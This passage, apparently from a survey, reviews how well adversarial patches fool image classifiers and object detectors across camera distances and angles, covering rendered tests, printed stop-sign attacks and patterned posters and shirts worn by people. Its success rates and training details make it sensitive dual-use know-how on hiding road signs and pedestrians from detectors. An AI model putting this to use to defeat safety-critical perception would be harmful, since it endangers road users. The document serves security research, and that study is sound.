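E = { θ in Θ such that S(θ) = 1 }

Each θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails. A condition consists of nine numbers, three each for the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object and its lens. The patch is the same in every condition. A patch that works only from straight ahead at close range has a small envelope, even if it never fails there.

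AdvScene reconstructs the scene by Gaussian splatting. As *R-PGA* describes it, the technique starts from a rough cloud of points, which other software estimates from photographs of the scene. Each point becomes a soft blob with a position, a stretched shape, an opacity and a colour. The splatting software adjusts these values until pictures rendered from the blobs closely match the photographs. It can then draw the scene from a new viewpoint by projecting the blobs onto the image and blending them.

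The patch is hard to add because an attack program computes it for only one picture, called the anchor view, which doesn't determine how the patched object looks from elsewhere. The blobs that already make up the object's surface are also often too coarse to reproduce the patch's fine pattern. Without extra blobs, the average colour error within the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. But if the software adds new blobs freely, they may float in front of the object and look right only from the anchor view.

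Yuan and Zhang therefore combine the two kinds of blob. The existing blobs keep their positions and change only in colour and opacity, which preserves the shape of the surface. The new blobs supply the detail and may move only slightly from a plane fitted to the front of the object. Further penalties discourage changes outside the patch, in the anchor view and in other views of the unpatched scene.

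Yuan and Zhang then vary each of the nine numbers in turn over 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each, which makes 2,457 views per scene. These views lie on nine lines through the anchor view, so they don't show what happens when two numbers, such as distance and azimuth, change together.

### The comparison with printed patches

To test the reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang used three traffic signs and four everyday items, such as a laptop and a binder. They attached a printed patch to each and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. They also made a pasted version by warping the flat patch to match the view and laying it over a clean render of the scene.

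| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
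| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The pasted patch overstated the attack's success most in close, oblique views, where it succeeded 60% of the time and the printed patch succeeded only 0.19% of the time. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting preserves the look of a patch that faces the camera, which a real patch loses as it turns. The 0.19% rate implies at least 500 or so photographs of the printed patch in these views, but they may show only a few of the seven objects.

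This comparison doesn't show that every method that draws on a flat image is inaccurate. The pasted patch was also 13 to 16 points off in the nearly head-on views within 3 m, where perspective hardly matters, so it had faults besides its handling of angle. Yuan and Zhang did not test REAP's method, which fits the perspective from known points on each sign and corrects the lighting.

They summarise the agreement as 1 minus the difference between the average success rates, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene overall. This overstates the agreement, because errors in different bins cancel out. AdvScene's success rate was too low in the closest head-on views and much too high beyond 3 m, where agreement dropped to 82.53% in one bin. The pasted patch scores 93.54% by the same measure, despite an error of 60 points in one bin. If each bin counts equally, the average error is about 6 points for AdvScene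 and 19 for the pasted patch. AdvScene is still clearly more accurate overall, although the pasted patch was closer to the photographs in three of the eight bins, including both beyond 3 m.

Every photograph has a matching render, so the researchers could have reported how often the two gave the same result. Equal averages don't guarantee matching results in each view. If the printed patch worked only in one half of the views and the rendered patch only in the other half, the measure would show 100% agreement even though the results differed in every view.

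The success rate at 1 to 3 m and beyond 45° was 66.89%, higher than from straight ahead at the same distance, so patches don't always stop working at steep angles. The patch's size in the image doesn't explain this, since at a given angle the patch looks larger from under 1 m, where it almost never worked. A fault in the photography is also unlikely, because AdvScene reproduced the high rate to within about 5 points. The mix of objects may differ between the bins, and some of the attacker's target labels were probably easier to produce than others. A breakdown by object would help test this explanation.

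The model attacked in this comparison was a Vision Transformer, which classifies whole images, and the patch had to produce a particular wrong label. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence that AdvScene predicts when a detector will miss an object, since a detector may respond to different details of the rendered surface. The table also has no bin for views beyond both 3 m and 45°.

### Moving the camera in front of detectors

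Yuan and Zhang ran their disappearance attacks on YOLOv8, a convolutional detector, and RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector. They used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo driving dataset. The patch normally covered 20% of the object. They report results as attack gain.

On CO3D, the patch made both detectors miss objects, and it worked over a wider range of views than attacks that had to make a classifier output a particular label. The gain was still highest around the anchor view and fell as the camera moved around the object or further away. Zooming out also reduced the gain by shrinking the patch in the image. Zooming in increased it at first, until the effect levelled off or the frame cropped out the surroundings. This fits the prediction that a longer focal length should restore much of the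 gain lost with distance.

Despite the similar labels, changing azimuth or elevation in these sweeps is equivalent to turning the object, while changing AdvScene's yaw or pitch only turns the camera. The drop in gain under yaw, pitch and image shift is therefore mostly an effect of the object's position in the frame. Geometry predicted little change with position at equal depth, except near the edges. The drop doesn't necessarily contradict this, because large shifts move the object to the edge.

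YOLOv8 and RT-DETR differed in how much performance they lost and in which changes of view affected them most. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 relies more on local texture and RT-DETR more on the whole object and its surroundings. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one detector of each kind, so the difference could also come from their training or score thresholds.

The Waymo results were weaker. The gain dropped faster as the view changed, and several curves were lopsided, with the gain dropping more when the camera moved one way than when it moved the same amount the other way. The choice of anchor view alone can cause this, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and the anchor view is usually not frontal. If the anchor view is 30° from frontal, moving the camera 30° towards the front makes the patch look 15% wider, while moving it 30° the other way makes it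 42% narrower. The attack could therefore work equally well at matching angles on either side of the sign's front and still produce a lopsided curve when measured from the anchor view.

Reconstruction errors may add to the unevenness. A passing car photographs a sign only from along the road, so the software has little data for reconstructing views from elsewhere. Signs are also usually more than 3 m from a car's camera, and at that range AdvScene overstated success against the classifier by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang say they concentrate on the near and medium distances where renders and photographs agreed best. The driving scenes therefore have the least support from physical tests, although they are closest to the use that worries people most.

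### Patch size and the terms used in training

Larger patches generally succeeded more often in AdvScene, as they did on REAP's signs, but patches of every size stopped working at unfavourable distances and angles. A larger patch raises the success rate more than it widens the range of distances and angles at which the attack works. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges.

Yuan and Zhang also compared components of the attack's training, using attacks meant to make classifiers output a particular wrong label. They computed patches with four strengths of expectation over transformation (EOT). The table lists two of the variables that EOT sampled.

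| EOT | Rotation in the picture | Size relative to the anchor view | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Fixed | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| Weak | ±5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | Slightly better |
| Strong (the default) | ±20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | Much wider in distance and angle |
| Very strong | ±30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | About the same as strong |

The levelling off at the end suggests that wider sampling stops helping once it covers most of the changes in the scene. The number of sampled views per training step also doubled from weak to strong and again from strong to very strong, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of range. Even the default range is narrow for a road. A size of 0.7 corresponds to a camera about 1.4 times as far away as in the anchor view, whereas a driver may approach a sign from ten times the distance at which it passes out of view.

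Training patches with only geometric changes, such as perspective, rotation and size, gave nearly all the benefit of the full mixture when the viewing angle changed. Patches trained only with blur and noise, or only with reduced camera resolution, hardly worked in most views. The full mixture worked better than geometry alone when the distance changed, which makes sense because distance also removes detail. On REAP, adding random colour changes or noise to the training made no clear difference. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% to 16.1% of the signs whatever the researchers added.

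Besides using EOT, attackers often add penalties to the objective. The non-printability score favours colours that a printer can reproduce. Total variation penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother. An ℓ₂ penalty limits the pattern's overall strength. In AdvScene, none of these penalties changed the envelope much, though smoother patterns did slightly better around the anchor distance and a little beyond it, as expected if distance destroys fine detail first.

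AdvScene renders the patch with the colours from the computer file, so a pattern is not penalised for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The printability result is therefore weak evidence of whether the printability score helps in practice. Finding out would require a test with printed patches.

Yuan and Zhang computed a patch for an object in one scene and put it on objects of the same category in other scenes. For example, they moved a patch from one book to others. The success rate fell almost to the rate without any patch. REAP's patches, by contrast, worked on many different signs of a class. The most likely reason is that each AdvScene patch was trained on a single anchor view and each REAP-S patch on 50 photographs. The criteria for success also differed, since any detector failure counted in REAP, while AdvScene's test required one particular label. A failure to transfer, even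 between two books, therefore does not necessarily mean that the objects are too different.

### Perspective, lighting and roll

REAP found that perspective matters little, while AdvScene found that viewpoint matters a great deal. The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. In REAP, Hingun and colleagues kept the camera where it was and changed only how accurately the software drew the patch. Road signs normally face the traffic, so most photographs from the road probably show them at modest angles, which hardly narrow a patch. The simplified rendering still resized the patch to fit the sign, which preserved most of the effect of distance. AdvScene moved the camera to positions from which the patch appeared narrow or small.

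Researchers also cannot use AdvScene to tell whether viewpoint or lighting affects an attack more, because its scenes keep the lighting under which they were captured. With relightable reconstructions like those in *R-PGA*, they could vary both for the same patch on the same object.

Yuan and Zhang found that roll had a weaker effect than the other changes of view, which they attributed to roll leaving the patch's size in the image almost unchanged. Roll also left the size almost unchanged in the experiments by Lennon and colleagues, yet patches trained without rotation failed almost as soon as they were turned. The results probably differ because AdvScene's default patches were trained with rotations of up to 20° either way. REAP's simple test also suggests that training matters, since changing the range of rotation used to compute the patch altered success by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

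The two experiments also rotated different things. AdvScene rolled the camera, which turned the object, background and patch together, so the patch stayed fixed relative to the object. Lennon and colleagues rotated only the patch and left the rest of the photograph upright. Camera roll and patch roll therefore need separate tests.

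## Altered road signs in front of a real camera

Tests with rendered patches leave out the effects of the printer, the paper and the camera's sensor. Researchers began testing printed stop signs with real cameras and detectors in 2017, and the first attacks worked so poorly that one group doubted whether any pattern could hide a sign from an approaching car. Over the next two years, members of that group, two other teams and the team whose signs had started the dispute all produced signs that detectors missed.

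### The first drive-by tests

Earlier researchers had printed altered pictures, photographed them up close and found that classifiers still mislabelled them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether such alterations would still work when the distance changed. They photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard methods to alter 100 of the sign images to fool YOLO. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. If the printed sign filled the width of the sheet, these distances correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m for a real sign 30 inches wide.

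| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Attack gain at 0.5 m | Attack gain at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast Sign (one large step) | 57% | 29% | 8 points | −1 point |
| Iterative (many small steps) | 29% | 27% | 36 points | 1 point |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change) | 34% | 33% | 31 points | −5 points |

The two stronger methods had a clear effect at 0.5 m and none at 1.5 m, as expected from geometry for patterns made of fine detail. The test at 1.5 m is weak, though, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance.

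Coarser patterns worked better. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. YOLO detected 67% of the unaltered signs at 0.5 m and 30% at 1.5 m. With the Fast Sign method, those rates fell to 47% and 7%. The attack therefore lowered detection by about the same amount at both distances (20 and 23 percentage points), although 23 points is only about seven of the 30 signs.

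They then made larger prints, still smaller than an actual stop sign, and fixed them to a real sign. They drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise, its results for altered and unaltered prints were similar, but the paper doesn't report frame totals. There is even less evidence on angle. In one laboratory trial, YOLO labelled an altered sign a toilet in two frames, from one angle and about 20 cm away.

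Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could correct for occasional detection errors by taking a majority over many frames. Their experiment supports this for the patterns they tested, but they computed each pattern on a single photograph, without accounting for other views. They also acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether a better-designed pattern would keep fooling the detector as the view changed.

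### The cropping argument

Evtimov and colleagues presented posters and stickers that made a classifier mislabel stop signs from many distances and angles, including from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the still pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

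Their explanation starts with how Evtimov's team cut the sign out of each photograph, resized it to 32 × 32 pixels and gave only that square to the classifier. The sign from the geometry example is 150 pixels wide at 5 m and 38 at 20 m, but 32 in both cases after cropping and resizing. Turning it by 60° at 5 m narrows it to 75 pixels, but stretching the crop into a square widens it again. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same picture each time. Distance starts to matter only beyond about 23 m, where the sign is less than 32 pixels wide and enlarging it cannot restore the lost detail.

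A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern can appear off-centre or at a different size within the box. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings. Each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifier received.

This argument is convincing as a criticism of the classifier tests, although Lu and colleagues had to infer how tightly Evtimov's team had cropped the signs. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the signs failed against detectors. Evtimov's team had computed the patterns for two small sign classifiers, so the patterns may not have transferred to other networks. Running a detector on the finished signs cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

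A better test is to compute a pattern directly for a detector and then move the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) did this with YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original place in the image. This is evidence that an attack's success depends on position, as is the later finding that moving a pasted patch by one pixel can ruin it. Eykholt and colleagues addressed the problem by varying the sign's position and rotation during training, and the resulting patterns worked in video.

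Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but they were careful not to claim that detectors were immune. They considered a pattern that worked only occasionally more likely to exist than one that worked from most views.

### A first success, mostly in front of trees

Three of the four sceptics produced the first counterexample. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used video frames filmed while approaching stop signs to compute three patterns meant to fool Faster R-CNN. When they pasted the first pattern into 110 frames, including the ones used to compute it, the detector found the sign in only one. When they printed the same pattern and drove past it, the detector found it in 121 of 185 frames (65%), slightly more often than a real sign nearby (58%). The second pattern was not much more effective.

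Only the third, which changed the sign's appearance far more, worked well when printed. The table shows the combined published counts for its darker and brighter prints.

| Distance | Altered sign found | Real sign found | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) | 41 points |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) | 63 points |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) | 10 points |

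Much of the difference in attack gain comes from the background. With trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77, an attack gain of 75 percentage points. Against the sky, the gain was 13 points overall. At close range against the sky, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the real one, although the pattern shows the most detail at that distance and the gain would be largest there if only geometry mattered.

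Lu and colleagues suggested that the sign may have blended into the trees. Chen and colleagues objected that even a person would have found it hard to see. Testing a sign repainted in similar dull colours, without a computed pattern, would have shown how much of the effect was ordinary camouflage. But the real sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, so the real sign was probably harder to detect, which makes the attack look less effective.

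The pattern's effect did not depend much on fine detail. When the researchers halved the resolution of the video frames and enlarged them again, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 72 of 209 frames instead of 78. Smaller patterns, confined to one region of the sign, were much less successful. Even when pasted digitally, they hid distant signs only sometimes and failed at medium and close range.

### ShapeShifter and its control sign

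Chen and colleagues designed the ShapeShifter attack to make Faster R-CNN mislabel a stop sign. The attack could change all of the red area but not the white letters. One pattern was designed to make the detector output the label "person", another "sports ball", and a third any wrong label.

The indoor test used 15 photographs of each sign, taken from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m). Only the photographs from 5 feet covered the full range of angles, from 0° to 60°, and all those from beyond 20 feet were head-on. The detector failed to label the sign a "stop sign" in 14 of the 15 photographs with the "person" pattern, 14 with the "sports ball" pattern and 11 with the third pattern. All three patterns failed at 60°, which Chen and colleagues attribute to training them without simulating the distortion caused by viewing angle. Fainter versions of the patterns succeeded in only 2, 8 and 8 photographs,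 respectively.

In a parking lot, they put each altered sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m).

| Pattern | Frames | Real sign found | Altered sign labelled "stop sign" | Altered sign given another label | Altered sign not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

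This is the clearest success of the early physical tests. Because the detector found the control sign in every frame, the attack gain is close to 100 points. The attack was designed to make the detector mislabel the sign, but in 71% of the frames the detector didn't detect the sign at all.

The 1,217 frames add up to about 51 seconds of video from three drives, so they provide much less evidence than 1,217 independent tests would. The results also depended on the scene. Faster R-CNN recognised the sign with the third pattern head-on at both 25 and 40 feet indoors, but never in the parking lot.

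The patterns were also closely fitted to one detector. With the third pattern, six of the seven other detectors tested found the stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs, and the seventh found it in 12.

### Stickers on part of the sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that covered the whole sign and two rectangular stickers that covered part of it. They started filming each sign from 30 feet (9 m) away and continued until it left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

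| Setting | Pattern | YOLOv2 (attacked directly) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Indoors | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Outdoors | Poster | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Outdoors | Stickers | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The attack's effect cannbe calculated from these figures without matching counts for an unaltered sign. This baseline matters most for Faster R-CNN, which reported a sign only if its confidence was at least 80%. The table also combines all distances and angles, although Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the patterns failed when distance, sharp angles or poor light blurred their detail.

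The stickers did particularly badly when the sign was partly out of the frame, but the poster kept working, probably because some of its pattern always remained in view. This difference would not appear if the sign stayed in the centre of every test image.

### Hiding a sign at 25 metres

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the tests to longer distances and wider angles. It reports success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles from −60° to 60°. The 92.4% comes from a disappearance attack on YOLOv3, filmed indoors in 784 frames with the camera facing the sign throughout. The rate in the corresponding outdoor test was 53%.

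Their separate outdoor tests by distance and angle are more informative because they repeated the tests with an unaltered sign. The first two columns of figures in the table below are averages over all the angles or distances in each row.

| Viewing condition | Missed with stickers | Missed without stickers | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 m, all four angles | 70% | 0.5% | about 70 points |
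| 20 to 25 m, all four angles | 89% | 15% | about 74 points |
| 0°, 5 to 25 m | 60% | 2% | about 58 points |
| 60°, 5 to 25 m | 83% | 9% | about 74 points |

The raw rate rose by 19 points between the two distances, but the attack gain rose by only about 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from YOLOv3 failing more often on distant signs even without the stickers. After subtracting such failures, the stickers still worked better at 60° than from straight ahead, although the geometric prediction was a sharp loss of effectiveness beyond about 40°.

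The training may account for part of this, since Zhao and colleagues included changes of size and perspective, while ShapeShifter's training left out the distortion at wide angles. Even without a pattern, a sign seen from the side or from far away may also score only just above the detection threshold, so a weak pattern would be enough to hide it. Detection rates alone cannot show how far above the threshold the unaltered signs scored. Plain stickers might also have hidden some of these signs, since the computed ones covered 20% to 25% of the sign, a share that does not change when a flat sign is turned.

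The stickers were also less effective when the sign was on a pole. Outdoors, they hid a sign without a pole from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames, but adding the pole reduced this to 53%. For Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 81% to 67%. A test with a loose sign held up in front of the camera therefore overstates the risk to a sign on the street.

In driving tests that began 25 m from the sign, the stickers worked in 72% of frames on a straight road at 30 km/h and in 60% at a crossroads. The attack also transferred to other detectors better than ShapeShifter did. Stickers computed for Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, but most of the outdoor rates for stickers computed for YOLOv3 were below 20%.

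These stickers were still easy to see. A red version, chosen to blend in with the sign, worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames against either detector.

### False signs and newer detectors

Zhao and colleagues also made a poster that detectors mistook for a stop sign. On a cloudy day, this fabrication attack succeeded in more than 98% of frames at every angle when the camera was 5 to 10 m away. It became weaker at long range and wide angles, which is the opposite of the trend for the disappearance attack. A false sign has to show the detector enough features of a stop sign, and distance and foreshortening remove them. The same loss of features helps a disappearance attack. The claim of success from 1 to 25 m and up to 60° covers both attacks, but they are strong at different distances and angles.

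The same distinction limits what can be learned from *AngleRoCL*, which tested more recent detectors. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce patches that detectors report as stop signs, and did not try to hide real signs. They printed 25 patches per method and photographed them beside a road at one fixed distance, at angles from −70° to 70° in steps of 10°. The table gives the average success rate over these angles for two existing methods, with and without the paper's addition, which is meant to make the patches work from more angles.

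| Detector | NDDA | NDDA with the addition | MAGIC | MAGIC with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3% | 69.9% | 39.7% | 83.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 7.7% | 16.0% | 4.3% | 27.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 15.2% | 60.8% | 17.3% | 72.5% |
| RT-DETR | 56.3% | 69.9% | 42.7% | 89.6% |
| YOLOv10 | 22.4% | 42.2% | 9.6% | 55.7% |

Ji and colleagues used only YOLOv5 in training, but training for angle clearly helped on the other detectors too. Newer detectors were not consistently harder to fool, since RT-DETR had some of the highest attack success rates and YOLOv3 the lowest. But a detector may accept an oddly coloured stop sign from the side simply because it is good at recognising stop signs from that angle. The same ability would make a real sign harder to hide, so these rates are weak evidence of how well disappearance attacks would work on the same detectors.

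### How much of the sceptics' case survived

The replies refuted the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector over a range of views. ShapeShifter's parking-lot test is the strongest evidence, because its control sign showed that the detector was otherwise working. The experiments also showed that a pattern designed to allow for inexact bounding boxes can still fool a detector.

Majority voting also looks less safe than Lu and colleagues had hoped. They expected a car to see the sign correctly from far away, before the pattern became clear enough to work. In the outdoor tests by Zhao and colleagues, the stickers hid the sign most often at long range and less often as the camera came closer. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, so if it first recognises the sign at 10 m, it is too late. Commercial sign recognition may behave differently, because it does more than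 run a single detector on separate frames.

The sceptics were right about much of the rest. Patterns had to visibly change a large part of the sign, and success at wide angles and long range depended heavily on the detector and the training. None of the four replies compared its pattern with a plain poster or sticker of the same size. The detectors in these disappearance tests all date from 2018 or earlier. REAP's rendered patches hid signs from DINO, a newer detector, but only in digital tests.

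The tests also covered few places, and the printed disappearance attacks with published success rates were all on stop signs, although Lu, Sibai and Fabry attacked faces digitally and Zhao and colleagues made patterns for a car and a computer monitor. Stop signs are flat and rigid and have one standard design, so it is unusually easy to keep a pattern working on them from one view to the next.

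## Printed patterns on people and cars

A stop sign is flat, so a patch on it covers the same share of the sign however the sign is turned. People and cars have surfaces that face several ways, and people also change shape as they move. Tests on people and cars therefore combine the effects of viewpoint with several effects that don't arise with a flat sign.

### Curved, flexible and large objects

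Suppose a person's torso is an upright cylinder 35 cm across, with a patch 24 cm wide wrapped around the front. The table compares this patch with a flat one of the same width, both seen from far away.

| Yaw of the person | Apparent width, flat patch | Apparent width, wrapped patch | Wrapped patch's share of the torso's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24 cm | 22 cm | 63% |
| 30° | 21 cm | 19 cm | 55% |
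| 60° | 12 cm | 11 cm | 32% |
| 90° | 0 cm | 4 cm | 11% |

Curvature alone narrows the patch only slightly, and a strip of the wrapped patch stays visible from the side, where a flat patch can't be seen. But the cylinder looks equally wide from every direction, so by 60° the patch's share of that width has halved. The pattern is also squeezed unevenly, and at 60° its near edge looks almost normal while its far edge has turned out of view. A real torso is wider than it is deep, so these figures are only a rough guide.

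Folds in clothing hide some strips of a printed pattern and tilt others, and an arm or a bag can cover part of it. *VFACamou* (2026) cites the body's movement and non-rigid shape as one reason physical attacks on pedestrian detectors are especially difficult.

A person's position also affects detection when they wear no printed pattern. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) shows that a detector's confidence depends on the light and on the person's distance, angle and height relative to the camera. Even a fixed street scene has blind spots where confidence is low, so a patch test there also needs recordings of the same person without the patch.

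Cars are rigid, but a flat patch on one side of a car is hard to see from the others.

### From pasted patches to posters and shirts

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* tested patterns pasted into photographs, printed as posters or printed on shirts. The pasted patterns lowered AP for people on every detector tested. This table gives some of the results.

| Patch on each person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
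|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed for Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The patch computed for YOLOv2 worked slightly better on Faster R-CNN than the one computed for Faster R-CNN itself. Faster R-CNN lost 61 points, and the grey patch alone accounts for 32 of them, so much of the effect comes from covering the object.

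For the printed test, the researchers took 630 photographs at 15 locations, with people holding ten different posters at two heights and two distances. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box for the person, and a partial success if its box covered less than half of the person. The computed posters worked better than the plain ones, but less well than the digitally pasted patches. The digital version of the best poster had cut Faster R-CNN's AP by almost three quarters, but the printed posters reduced its accuracy only slightly. The researchers say that digital and physical results correlate well, but for this detector the digital test predicted the physical results poorly.

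To find out why the printed patches lost effectiveness, the researchers printed 20 photographs of people, laid small printed patches on them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" had no folds or curved surfaces, yet the patches on them worked only slightly better than the full-sized posters. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. This fits the earlier finding that slight blur undoes much of a pasted patch's effect. The comparison doesn't show that body shape is unimportant, because the posters were flat too.

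The shirts are the better test of shape. The researchers photographed a person at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, wearing each of eight shirts and then none of them. The shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs and worked poorly against other detectors. Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs, so the standard error on a rate of 50% is about 8 percentage points, and more if photographs from one location tend to give the same result.

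AP fell further than expected from the success rate, because the detectors often drew several boxes around parts of the wearer. These boxes count as errors in AP, but a system that receives them still has some evidence that someone is there.

Whether the pattern was printed on a poster or a shirt also affected which detectors it fooled. FCOS, a detector that scores how central each point is to an object, was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the shirts. The researchers suggest that a poster hides the middle of the body, while a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training photographs. However, the plain posters hid the same area and did not fool FCOS, so hiding the middle of the body cannot be the whole explanation.

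Simulating crumpled cloth while optimising the patterns made them less effective, both on posters and on shirts. This is surprising, because simulating a distortion should help the patterns withstand it. The researchers think the added distortions made the optimisation too difficult. If so, the result doesn't show that folds are harmless to the patterns.

### The same pattern on another class

The researchers tested digitally whether a pattern for one class of object would work on another, which could not be predicted from geometry. They computed patches for people, buses and horses and placed each patch on objects from all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. The table gives the AP for six of the classes.

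| Class | No patch | Grey patch | Patch for people | Patch for buses | Patch for horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Car | 86.5 | 19.6 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 26.4 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 27.9 |
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 29.5 | 35.3 |

The patch computed for people lowered AP more than the grey patch did in all 20 classes. It also hid buses and horses better than the patches computed for those classes. The patch computed for horses hid horses less well than the grey patch did, and it lowered AP more than the grey patch in only half of the classes. Whether a patch's class matched the object's class therefore mattered less than how good the patch was.

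The researchers suggest that the patch for people transfers well because people appear alongside most other objects in the training photographs. It may also have been trained on more varied examples, since people are by far the most common class in COCO. In detectors that first propose regions, it probably also transfers because the attack lowers the objectness score shared by all classes. Saha and colleagues found little effect on other classes, but their patch sat in a corner of the picture and targeted the score of one class.

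Some of the apparent transfer between object types comes from merely covering the object. The patch for people cut the AP for cars by 76 points, but the plain grey patch cut it by 67. For aeroplanes, the grey patch accounted for nearly all of the drop. The evidence of transfer is much clearer for televisions, most of which remained detectable behind the grey patch but not behind the computed one.

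### Cardboard people at 2 to 9 metres

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* pools its results across distances and angles. To test these separately, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* replaced the volunteers with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed the patterns on a flat screen in front of them. This kept the pose, lighting and patch position the same while the pattern changed. The researchers filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below. They repeated the tests with a black screen and with random noise.

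They averaged the detector's highest objectness score from each frame instead of counting misses. These scores show how detectable each cut-out was to begin with, which the stop-sign tests did not establish.

With a black screen or noise, the score generally fell as the camera moved back. The computed patterns also had less effect at longer range, so the scores with and without an attack converged. The decline was uneven, with large spikes for some cut-outs. The researchers attributed this to other factors, such as the light and the camera's processing.

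They expected the attack to be strongest from straight ahead and to weaken towards both sides. The results followed this only roughly, and they call it remarkable that the patterns still had an effect at the widest angles. It is less remarkable given the geometry, because a flat screen looks 29% narrower at 45° and only 6% shorter at 20° above or below, whereas moving from 2 m to 9 m shrinks its apparent area by a factor of 20. A flat cut-out also narrows along with the screen in front of it, as a road sign does with its patch, so the screen covers the same share of the cut-out at every angle, which would not be true of a real body.

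It's unclear how much body shape contributed to these patterns' failures on real people, because those trials differed from the cut-out tests in many other ways.

The patterns also transferred less well to other detectors in physical tests. In digital tests, the two new patterns, computed for YOLOv2, lowered the AP of the smallest YOLOv5 model from 100 to between 27 and 34, and that of Faster R-CNN to about 70. The researchers repeated these tests with the camera and judged the results not good enough to report. Leaving out such results makes physical transfer look more successful in published work than it was in the experiments.

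### Recovery with distance

To test defences, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles from −90° to 90° and at five light levels. They report that the patches became less effective with distance, with AP rising from 60% to 85%. They describe the range as 0 to 9 m, although the shortest distance they list is 3 m.

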